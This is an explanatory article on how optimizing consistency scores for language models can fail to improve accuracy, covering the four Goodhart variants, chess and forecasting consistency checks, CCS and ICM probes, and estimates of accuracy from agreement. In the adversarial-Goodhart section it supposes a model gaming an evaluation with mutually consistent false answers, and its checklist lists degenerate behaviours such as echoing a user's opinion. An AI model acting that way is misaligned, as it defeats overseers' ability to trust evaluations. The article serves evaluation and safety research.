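# Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart failures in consistency metrics for language models

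## Consistency scores and the four ways optimizing them can fail

A consistency score measures how much a language model's answers agree with one another. An evaluator can compute it without knowing which answers are right. Researchers use these scores to judge models, choose among a model's answers and train new models, hoping that a model that answers consistently also answers truthfully.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure that used to track a goal tends to stop tracking it once people start optimizing the measure. Here the measure, or proxy, is consistency and the goal is accuracy, so the practical question is when a rise in consistency means a rise in accuracy.

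### Catching an error without an answer key

Ordinary evaluation requires known correct answers, which some questions lack. The question may be about a future event, the model may already play a game better than anyone who could grade it, or competent people may disagree about the right legal decision. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) start from the observation that evaluators can still catch mistakes in these cases.

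*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A forecasting system might give a 30% probability that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote and, when asked separately, a 40% probability that the same candidate wins by at least 5%. At least one of these probabilities must be wrong, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. We can know this before the election, but we can't tell from the two numbers alone which one is wrong.

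The formal version goes like this. Let $f$ be the model and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ some inputs, each with a correct answer $y_i$ that exists even if no one knows it. A consistency check consists of a condition $P$ on the inputs and a condition $Q$ on the answers. People must be able to verify both, and whenever $P$ holds of the inputs, $Q$ must hold of the correct answers. The model is consistent with respect to the check if, for all inputs,

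$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow Q(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)).$$

In the election case, $P$ is "the event in $x_1$ implies the event in $x_2$", and $Q$ is $f(x_1) \le f(x_2)$. A violation means the model made an error, because if it had answered every input correctly, its answers would be the $y_i$, and $Q$ would hold. A consistency score summarizes many such checks, for instance as the share of violations or their average size. Similarly, *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages a function over the model's answers that equals 0 when the answers satisfy the relation and −1 when they don't.

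Chess is a good test bed because engines play far above human level and the rules still require certain positions to have the same value. Fluri and colleagues compared the ratings that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, gave to such positions, on a scale from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights doesn't change the position's value. Yet across seven random rotations and reflections, Leela's rating shifted by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 generated positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Swapping White's setup with Black's shifted the rating by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of 400,000 positions from a game database.

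Another check compares the rating before and after the engine's own recommended move. The rating already assumes best play, so the move should barely change it. In a position from one master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, recommended a rook move, and put the chance at 0% after the rook moved. The move was a blunder that gave White an opportunity to checkmate.

Large failures like this were rare, but their frequency depended on how the positions were chosen. A genetic algorithm that searched for inconsistent boards found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. Increasing Leela's search eightfold cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

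Language models did far worse at forecasting. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for the probability of an event and separately for the probability of its opposite. The two should add up to 1, but in 10.9% of pairs the sum was off by more than 0.2. On a check that uses Bayes' rule, which requires $\Pr(A \mid B)\Pr(B)$ to equal $\Pr(B \mid A)\Pr(A)$, 58.8% of the question sets showed a strong violation. Yuan and colleagues found that the problem persists in a newer forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with news search. Its mean squared error on pairs of opposite questions was 0.047, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.2. However, most of the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two simple checks, one for chains of implied outcomes and one for outcomes of which exactly one can occur, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which checks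 it includes.

### What a pass is worth

A failed check proves an error, provided that $P$ really held. That condition is most often in doubt for paraphrases, because two wordings that look equivalent can describe slightly different events. Fluri and colleagues reviewed their paraphrases by hand and still acknowledged that some bad pairs might remain. Passing a check, however, doesn't show that the answers are correct, since a forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question passes every negation check.

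A model that does better on one consistency check may not do better on another. When the same researchers prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations of the paraphrase check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

A good consistency score can provide statistical evidence of accuracy. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a later forecasting study by Paleka and others in which more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. Such a correlation is the reason to use consistency as a proxy, and the Goodhart failures are ways that correlation can break down.

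### Samples, rephrasings and logical relations

Consistency scores differ in the relation that links the inputs, and so in the mistakes they can expose.

The simplest relation is identity, which is tested by asking the model the same question several times. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and running it usually means drawing from that distribution, which is called sampling. Agreement among repeated samples shows how concentrated the distribution is, so it exposes intermittent errors but not stable ones. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, drew five answers per question from several models on the American law school admission test. GPT-5's first answers were wrong on two of the 77 questions in the newest test, and taking its most frequent answer instead fixed neither. On 1,037 older questions, the same method corrected 18 of roughly 28 first-answer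 mistakes, so agreement was informative there but didn't guarantee a correct answer.

A model agrees across rephrasings when it gives the same answer to a question however the question is worded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions. They removed the randomness of sampling, so that only the wording could change the answer. Average accuracy typically changed by 5 percentage points or less, but up to 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting answers. On the factual questions, they compared grades (correct, incorrect, not attempted) rather than the answers themselves, so two different wrong answers counted as agreement, and the real rate of disagreement is, if anything, higher.

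Logical consistency checks use related questions whose answers may differ: an event and its negation, a chain of progressively weaker claims, or a set of outcomes where exactly one must happen. These checks are harder to pass by giving every question the same answer. For example, if a model assigns 50% to each of four mutually exclusive outcomes, its probabilities add up to 200%.

Contrapositives and double negations fall somewhere between rephrasing and logic, and Gu and Chen (2026) show in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* that the type of rewording matters a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered both a question and its passive-voice version correctly 98.7% of the time, but only 72.4% of the time when the second version was the contrapositive (which turns "if A then B" into "if not B then not A"). The model got 98.9% of the original questions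 right, but it got all five versions of a question right only 60.3% of the time. This last figure is called "family consistency", but calculating it requires an answer key. A consistency score calculated without a key would give full marks to a model that answered "cannot be determined" to all five versions, even when the true answer was yes or no.

### From measuring to training

An evaluator who only reads off a consistency score, as in the chess experiments, puts no optimization pressure on it, but one who uses consistency to select answers or models does. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning 40 times for each question and chose the final answer by majority vote. Accuracy on a set of grade-school math problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time.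 They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, end in the same answer more often than incorrect ones do. An engineer can apply the same principle to models by keeping the most consistent of several.

Training goes further and changes the model, usually through reinforcement learning. The model samples answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and an update makes high-reward answers more probable. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a form in which the reward comes from a second model that has learned from human preferences. A consistency reward needs no human judgments. *TTRL* (2025), for example, gives an answer a reward of 1 if it matches the majority of the model's own samples and 0 if it doesn't. The majority answer becomes a pseudo-label, an answer that the model produced and that the training procedure treats as correct.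 *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines the wider class as any training that pushes a model toward similar outputs across related inputs or samples without labeled target outputs. Pres and colleagues want developers to do more of this training, but recommend pairing it with an ordinary objective that rewards helpful answers or with a limit on how far the model may drift.

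The common restraint is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution $p$ has moved from the original model's distribution $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence between the trained model and the original is zero when they have the same output probabilities, and it grows as the trained model assigns more probability to answers that the original rarely produced. Developers subtract a multiple of it from the reward, so moving away from the original model helps only if it raises the reward by more than the penalty.

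Optimization pressure is how hard a process pushes on the proxy, whether through the number of candidates it compares or the number of training steps it takes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recounts experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on learned rewards. Under enough pressure, performance as scored by a better judge eventually fell, even though the training reward could keep rising. This happened both with reinforcement learning and when they picked the best-scoring of many samples.

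### Four mechanisms behind one law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Goodhart remarked on statistical regularities that break down when policymakers use them for control. People have since applied his remark to almost any metric that goes wrong. Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms in 2017, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave each a simple model.

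In their setup, a regulator, meaning whoever does the optimizing, wants states of the world with a high value of the goal $G$. The regulator cannot act on $G$ directly, so it uses a metric $M$ and keeps only the states where $M$ reaches some threshold. For consistency scores, a "state" is a candidate answer or a whole model.

| Kind | With M as consistency and G as accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Regressional | The candidates with the highest M owe part of their lead to noise, so their G improves less than their M. |
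| Extremal | M tracked G among ordinary models, but at very high M the old relation no longer holds. |
| Causal | M and G are correlated, but the change that raises M does not act on G. |
| Adversarial | An agent whose aims differ from the overseer's acts on M, or on its relation to G, so that a high M serves those aims. |

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is modeled as $M = G + \varepsilon$, where $G$ is the goal and $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise. Selecting for a large $M$ favors large values of both $G$ and $\varepsilon$. If the two are normal, independent and equally variable, noise makes up half of a winner's lead over the mean, on average. The goal still improves, but by less than the proxy. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with basketball, where height helps but a random seven-footer is probably worse than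 the best player, who may be much shorter. Only an exact metric avoids the effect entirely.

Normally distributed noise is a mild case because very large errors are rare. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes later formal work on what happens when they are common. Selection stays useful as long as extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. If the errors have the heavier tail, selecting harder can become useless, and in the worst case it lowers the goal's value.

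Extremal Goodhart comes in two subtypes. In model insufficiency, the regulator has learned a simplified relation that fits the range observed so far. $M$ then equals $G$ plus a term that stays small in that range and grows outside it, much as a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve. In a change of regime, the relation itself is different beyond some point $a$:

$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a. \end{cases}$$

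Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. His height did not come from the process that makes ordinary tall people good at basketball. Similarly, an evaluator who has only seen consistency scores between 60% and 90% has no data on what produces a score of 100%, which a model can reach by ignoring the question.

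Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal failures. Causal failures occur only when the regulator intervenes, because they result from the regulator's change to the system. An engineer who picks the most consistent of ten finished models therefore risks regressional and extremal failures, while one who trains a model to be consistent also risks causal failures. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where the regulator can intervene.

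- **Shared cause.** Some factor $X$ drives both $M$ and $G$, and the regulator sets $X$ to its maximum. Suppose that larger models are both more consistent and more accurate, and a developer makes every model as large as possible. Accuracy may well improve. But size no longer varies, so whatever correlation remains between consistency and accuracy has to come from something else, and the score has become a poorer guide to further choices.
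- **Intermediary.** $G$ affects $X$, which affects $M$, and the regulator sets $X$. A model that can solve a problem tends to concentrate its probability on the solution, and that concentration makes its samples agree. A developer can get the concentration directly by lowering the temperature, a setting that sharpens the distribution before sampling. The samples then agree more, and the model knows nothing it didn't know before.
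- **Metric manipulation.** The regulator sets $M$ itself, like a teacher who changes the grades. A developer could have the system compute one forecast and report 1 minus that number for the opposite question. Every negation pair would add up to 1, with no new information behind either forecast.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent. In Manheim and Garrabrant's "adversarial misalignment", this agent knows which metric the regulator will select on and exploits the gap between that metric and the regulator's goal. In their model, the regulator's metric is $M_R = G_R + X$ and the agent selects states by $M_A = G_A \cdot X$, where $G_R$ and $G_A$ are the regulator's and the agent's goals. The agent's selection correlates $G_A with large values of $X$. When the regulator later selects for a high $M_R$, it favors large values of $X$ and therefore also the agent's goal. If passing an evaluation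 served a language model's own goal, the model could do something similar by giving false answers that are consistent with each other.

In the cobra effect, the regulator gives the agent an incentive, so the agent's goal becomes $G_A + M_R$, and the agent raises $M_R$ through some cause $Y$ that the regulator had not considered. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. A consistency reward is an incentive of this kind, but a model under training may not be an agent in the way a cobra breeder is. If the model has aims of its own and uses the reward to serve them, the failure is adversarial. If training has merely strengthened whatever behavior earned the reward, the failure looks more like the causal kind. The consistency score would be the same in both cases. Manheim and Garrabrant accept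 that their categories often occur together, so the boundaries between them are open to dispute.

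## Listing the wrong behaviors that would pass every check

Before using a consistency score to select or train a model, an evaluator should write down exactly how the score works and list its degenerate solutions, which are behaviors that earn a perfect score regardless of accuracy. For example, if the only check compares answers to paraphrased questions, a model can pass by answering "yes" to everything. Optimization can end at any of these behaviors, and the evaluator can't detect this from the score alone.

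At least one wrong set of answers always passes, unless the evaluator already knows the right ones. A valid check holds for the correct answers whatever they turn out to be, so it has to hold in every situation that the evaluator can't yet rule out. Let $W$ be the set of those situations, and let $y(w)$ be the answers that would be correct in situation $w$. Then

$$\{\,y(w) : w \in W\,\} \subseteq \{\text{answer patterns that pass every check}\}.$$

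Only one situation in $W$ is real. Answers that would be correct in a different situation can be wrong in the real one and still pass every check. Adding checks doesn't change this, because each check relates the model's answers only to each other.

Mathematical questions are only an apparent exception. Just one set of answers is possible even in principle, so enough checks could rule out all the others. But an evaluator who can verify all those checks can also work out the answer from them, so the checks amount to a proof.

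### Three questions about a well

Suppose an evaluator asks a model three yes-or-no questions about a well that nobody has measured. Is it deeper than 100 meters (A)? Is it deeper than 200 meters (B)? Is it 200 meters deep or less (C)? The well is in fact 150 meters deep, so the correct answers are yes, no, yes. The three questions allow $2^3 = 8$ answer patterns.

| A | B | C | Yes to B requires yes to A | Exactly one yes among B and C | Correct answers |
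| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes | pass | fail | 2 |
| yes | yes | no | pass | pass | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | pass | pass | 3 |
| yes | no | no | pass | fail | 2 |
| no | yes | yes | fail | fail | 1 |
| no | yes | no | fail | pass | 0 |
| no | no | yes | pass | pass | 2 |
| no | no | no | pass | fail | 1 |

The first check removes two patterns and leaves six. The second leaves three, only one of which is true.

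Adding a third check, "No to A requires yes to C", doesn't help. The rule is valid, but all three remaining patterns already satisfy it. They are the correct answers for wells of 250, 150 and 50 meters, so any rule that removed one of them would reject the correct answers about some well. To rule out more patterns, the evaluator has to learn something about this well. If a 120-meter rope doesn't reach the bottom, the answer to A must be yes, and two patterns remain. If a 180-meter rope then does reach the bottom, only the true pattern remains.

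One degenerate solution is to answer every question about every well as if the well were 250 meters deep. A model that did this would pass all the checks on any number of wells but be fully right only about the deep ones.

A pattern that passes can be less accurate than one that fails. "Yes, no, no" contradicts itself but gets two answers right, while "yes, yes, no" passes both checks but gets only one right. A model that removed the contradiction by changing its answer on B from "no" to "yes" would become more consistent and less accurate.

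Larger sets of questions make the checks look more powerful than they are. Pairing each of 20 unrelated questions with its opposite gives 40 questions and $2^{40}$ possible answer patterns, about 1.1 trillion. The negation checks eliminate all but about one in a million of these, but that still leaves $2^{20}$ patterns, or 1,048,576, and all but one of them are wrong.

So something besides the checks has to pick out the true pattern. Two well-known methods rely on what a language model has learned from its training text.

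### Contrast-consistent search

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted a probe to separate true statements from false ones without labeled examples. They reasoned that truth obeys logical rules that few other features in a model would obey, so searching for a feature that obeys them might find truth.

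Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question $q_i$ into two statements: $x_i^+$, which answers it "yes", and $x_i^-$, which answers it "no". The researchers record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average activation of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and do the same for the "no" statements, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word. The probe then converts each activation into a probability $p$ that the statement is true. Training minimizes

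$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2 \Big).$$

The first term uses a negation check to measure consistency, so a probe could satisfy that term alone by assigning 0.5 to every statement. The second term measures confidence and rules out this solution by penalizing the probe unless it gives either the statement or its negation a probability close to 0.

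Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment to balance their answers between the two options, gave 67.2%. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers put absurd questions and answers at the start of the prompt, the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so the researchers cautioned that the drop may have come from the odd format rather than from imitation of falsehoods.

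A probe gets the same loss as its mirror image, which labels every truth false and every falsehood true. Burns and colleagues reported whichever version scored higher, which requires labels, but they also described a way to choose without them. If two statements have opposite truth values, the claim that both are true must be false, so one can choose the version that labels it false. Like the second check on the well, this removes one wrong pattern and leaves others, such as the coherent opinions of a mistaken person.

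### Why any yes-or-no feature fits

A year later, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the loss has nothing specific to do with truth. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$. Writing $h$ for $h(q_i)$, the two terms of the loss are

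$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0.$$

The second is zero because either $h$ or $1-h$ is 0. The loss therefore has a perfect solution for each of the $2^n$ ways to answer $n$ questions. The same formula applies to the 20 pairs of opposites.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Any trained probe can be changed to give any other classification of the questions by replacing $p$ with $1-p$ for both statements wherever the probe and that classification disagree. Under a corrected version of the loss that treats 0 and 1 alike, the new probe has exactly the same loss as the original, so a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found truth.

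These proofs show that such solutions exist, but a simple probe may be unable to express most of them, and training may never reach them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what probes learn when the prompts contain a planted distraction. In one experiment with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, they asked whether movie reviews were positive or negative and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding them reduced accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing, and many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

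A more realistic version added the opinion of a character named Alice, again assigned at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and did badly on the reviews themselves. A single mention of her opinion had little effect on the probes for T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, but they showed a similar pattern when Alice repeated her opinion.

In a third experiment, Alice stated no view on the question, but the prompt described her as an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company. Nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave the wrong answer Alice would give on company texts while doing well on all other topics. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer on those texts, so the effect depends on the method as well as the prompt.

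It's less clear that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. The researchers point out that in the experiment with her stated opinion, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the word for her opinion matched the statement's last word.

If the loss doesn't favor truth, CCS probably succeeds because truth is prominent in the activations. Burns and colleagues had also tried principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most and uses no consistency rule beyond the paired statements. It reached 70.1%, almost as much as CCS. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, later removed each term of the loss in turn and tested the resulting probes on five datasets where CCS works well. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% with only the confidence term, and from 60% to 70% with only the consistency term. They found that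 the confidence term pushes the probe toward directions in which the activations vary a lot. On these datasets, truth happened to lie in such a direction.

One response is to add more logical rules, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this will be enough. A coherent person's opinions obey the same rules as the truth, and representing many people's opinions helps a model predict human writing. They also discuss Burns's suggestion that only a few truth-like features exist, so researchers could list them all and identify the right one. They expect there to be far too many to list, because text on the internet reflects the beliefs of many political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people. Nobody has counted these features, so the disagreement is unresolved.

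### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, accepted that prominent features had often led CCS astray, and tried to solve the problem by asking for more than logical consistency. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a whole set of claims as true or false and scores the labels together. It uses a pretrained model, meaning one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. For a set $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

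$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D).$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same math problem correct. $\alpha$ sets the balance between mutual predictability and contradictions.

Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

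1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the existing labels.
3. Repair any contradictions this creates by trying the consistent combinations and keeping the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if $U$ rises. If it falls, keep the change only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.

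Earlier labels can still change, so accuracy fell only moderately even when all the initial labels were wrong. Wen and colleagues then trained models on the final labels and compared them with models trained on correct labels or, for the last task in the table, on labels from human annotators.

| Task | ICM | Correct or human labels | CCS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking solutions to grade-school math problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
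| Recognizing common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

Models far outperform people at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. ICM reached about 80% accuracy on this task, compared with 60% for human annotators. The researchers also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Its average score matched that of an assistant trained with Anthropic's own human labels, though it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding.

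Giving every claim the same label is also a degenerate solution for mutual predictability. If all the other labels are "true", the next one is easy to predict. Without the contradiction count, the search almost always ended with identical labels on Alpaca, but rarely on TruthfulQA. A simple rule that two replies can't each be better than the other removes this solution on Alpaca.

The rule doesn't determine which concept the labels will follow. To show this, Wen and colleagues built a task around an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. They asked the model only which of two poems was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. Labels that tracked literary quality, for example, could satisfy every rule and be highly predictable. ICM can recover a concept only if it is already prominent enough in the pretrained model for the search to settle on it.

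*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to all of them together. In the paper's example, a model assigns probability 0.3 to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 0.175 to each of four combinations without mayonnaise. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer, even though, for each food alone, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries. Which answer is most coherent depends entirely on the probabilities that the model learned in pretraining, and the method should succeed where those probabilities approximate the truth well.

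Their accuracy guarantee also requires some correct labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between accuracy on $N$ randomly chosen labeled questions and accuracy on all questions is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $\chi$ is the coherence, a negative number that is closer to zero for more coherent answers. For $\chi = -100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, 1,000 labeled questions limit the gap to about 0.32. With 100 labeled questions the limit exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out. Coherence makes each label more informative, but it can't replace all of them.

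### Harder tests in 2026

Much of ICM's improvement seems to come from making the task clear to the model rather than from coherence. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried much simpler methods on the same datasets. Putting a few example claims with random labels into the prompt closed 53–93% of the gap between asking the model directly and giving it many correctly labeled examples. A method that reused the model's own predictions as examples and enforced the logical rules closed 83–100%. They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled 256 examples, and without an answer key nobody would know when to stop.

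They also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA result. Wen and colleagues describe their consistency rule there as "two different answers cannot both be true", but the rule they used brought in outside information, because it required answers with the same correct label to receive the same label. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the correct label for London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg is "false". Four answers can be marked true or false in 16 ways. The rule as described would allow five of these, with at most one answer marked true. The rule as used allows two, all true or all false, so recognizing that London is wrong also determines the labels of the other three.

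The standard datasets are also unusually favorable, because in most of them truth is the most prominent difference between the claims. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets where it isn't. They tested CCS, principal component analysis and the method of reusing the model's predictions as examples, which they chose over ICM because it needs less compute. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a math problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

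The prompt asked whether political statements from a fact-checking site were factually correct, but nearly every method produced labels that fit the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exceptions combined many principal components into one prediction, and even these didn't help reliably on other datasets. When the researchers mixed math solutions with political value judgments, which have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident about the politics as about the math. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add in a summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that reusing predictions led the model to mark all the politically liberal answers as correct.

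Work on truth probes suggests a partial remedy. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that a probe fit only on cases where the model does as instructed can't distinguish the truth from the answer the instructions call for, even when the activations still contain the truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a probe trained partly on cases where the instructions conflict with the truth. In tests with models playing characters who deny facts, it was the only probe that never scored below 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training a probe this way requires examples where someone already knows the truth.

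### A checklist of candidate behaviors

An evaluator can start with four wrong behaviors and work out, for each, which of the planned checks it would pass.

| Wrong behavior | What it passes | What can expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed answer to every question | Repeated samples, paraphrases and implications | A question paired with its opposite, or a set with exactly one right option |
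| A widely shared misconception | Every check, if the answers to related questions fit the misconception | Questions with known answers, chosen because many people get them wrong |
| The views of a simulated person | Every check, if the person's views are coherent | Removing or replacing the person in the prompt, and known facts that the person would deny |
| The user's opinion | Every check that keeps the stated opinion the same | Asking again with the opposite opinion stated |

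Noncommittal answers, such as 50% or "cannot be determined", belong on the list whenever the score doesn't reward commitment.

For each wrong behavior, the evaluator should then add a check that it would fail. This is easy for giving fixed answers, which can also emerge during training, and for repeating the user's opinion. It's harder for answering as a simulated person would, because the model may adopt a point of view that the prompt never mentions.

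A misconception is the hardest case, because the model may repeat it under every prompt. A model that says people use only 10% of their brains can say so however the question is worded, and can also deny that people use more than half. A question about brain scans might produce a contradiction, but that wouldn't show which answer is wrong. To find out, the evaluator needs at least a few questions with independently verified answers.

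## Estimating how much accuracy a high score implies

An evaluator with some verified answers can estimate how much accuracy a given consistency score implies. In regressional Goodhart, the score is a noisy measurement of accuracy, so part of any high score comes from something other than being right. The evaluator has to estimate the size of that part, both for single questions and for whole models.

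### When two samples agree

Suppose that a model gives the correct answer to a question with probability $p$ and gives wrong answer $j$ with probability $q_j$. If we draw two independent samples, both are correct with probability $p^2$, and both are the same wrong answer $j$ with probability $q_j^2$. So

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{two samples agree}) = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + \sum_j q_j^2}.$$

The denominator is the probability that the samples agree at all. Three questions show how much depends on the wrong answers:

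| Correct answer | Wrong answers | Samples agree | Correct if they agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | four at 0.1 each | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | one at 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | one at 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.16 |

The model is equally accurate on the top two questions, but agreement is much better evidence of a correct answer when the model's wrong answers are scattered. On the bottom question, the samples agree most often and are least likely to be right.

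Dividing the formula by $p$ shows that agreement raises the probability of being correct only if $p > p^2 + \sum_j q_j^2$. This means $p$ must be above 1/2 if there is a single wrong answer, or above 1/5 if there are four equally likely wrong answers. Agreement among more samples strengthens the effect, whether it raises or lowers the probability. If five samples all agree, the exponent 2 becomes 5, and the probabilities in the last column become 0.9995, 0.88 and 0.01.

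An evaluator usually has a mixture of questions and can't tell them apart. Suppose half are like the top row and half like the bottom row. A single answer is then right 45% of the time. When two samples agree, their answer is right $(0.36 + 0.09)/(0.40 + 0.58)$, or 46%, of the time. Agreement is almost worthless as evidence on the mixture because it sharply raises the chance that an answer is right on top-row questions and sharply lowers it on bottom-row questions. With more samples, the evaluator could see that one answer comes up 70% of the time, but not whether that answer is right.

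Real models often have a favorite wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models (2025), sampling each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options, 77% of the time GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement less often (62%), and its majority answer was then wrong less often (36%). Some of the agreement seems to have come from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 of the questions, mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though the sample was small and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

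Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used the same data to measure how much of the agreement on wrong answers could be explained by a model giving one wrong answer more often than the others. They used some of the runs to estimate how often the model gives each answer to each question, simulated independent samples at those rates, and compared them with a held-back run. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Simulations that spread the wrong answers evenly reproduced only 34–55%. For five open-weight models, the most common wrong answers explained practically all of the agreement. In the formula, $\sum_j q_j^2$ tends to be large because one $q_j$ is large.

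### Choosing between models

For whole models we can return to $M = G + \varepsilon$, where $M$ is the consistency score, $G$ is accuracy and $\varepsilon$ is the error. If $G$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and normally distributed across the candidate models, the best estimate of a model's accuracy from its score $m$ is

$$E[G \mid M = m] = \bar{G} + \lambda\,(m - \bar{M}), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)},$$

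where $\bar{G}$ and $\bar{M}$ are the averages over all candidates. The factor $\lambda$ is less than 1, so it shrinks the model's lead. If accuracy and error vary equally, $\lambda = 1/2$, and a model that leads by 10 points in consistency should lead by only 5 in accuracy. If the error has a third of the variance of accuracy, the expected lead is 7.5 points. If it has three times the variance, the expected lead is 2.5.

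Testing on more questions reduces only the part of $\varepsilon$ that comes from random sampling. A model that concentrates its wrong answers on one option more than other models do will have an inflated score on every test of the same kind, however long.

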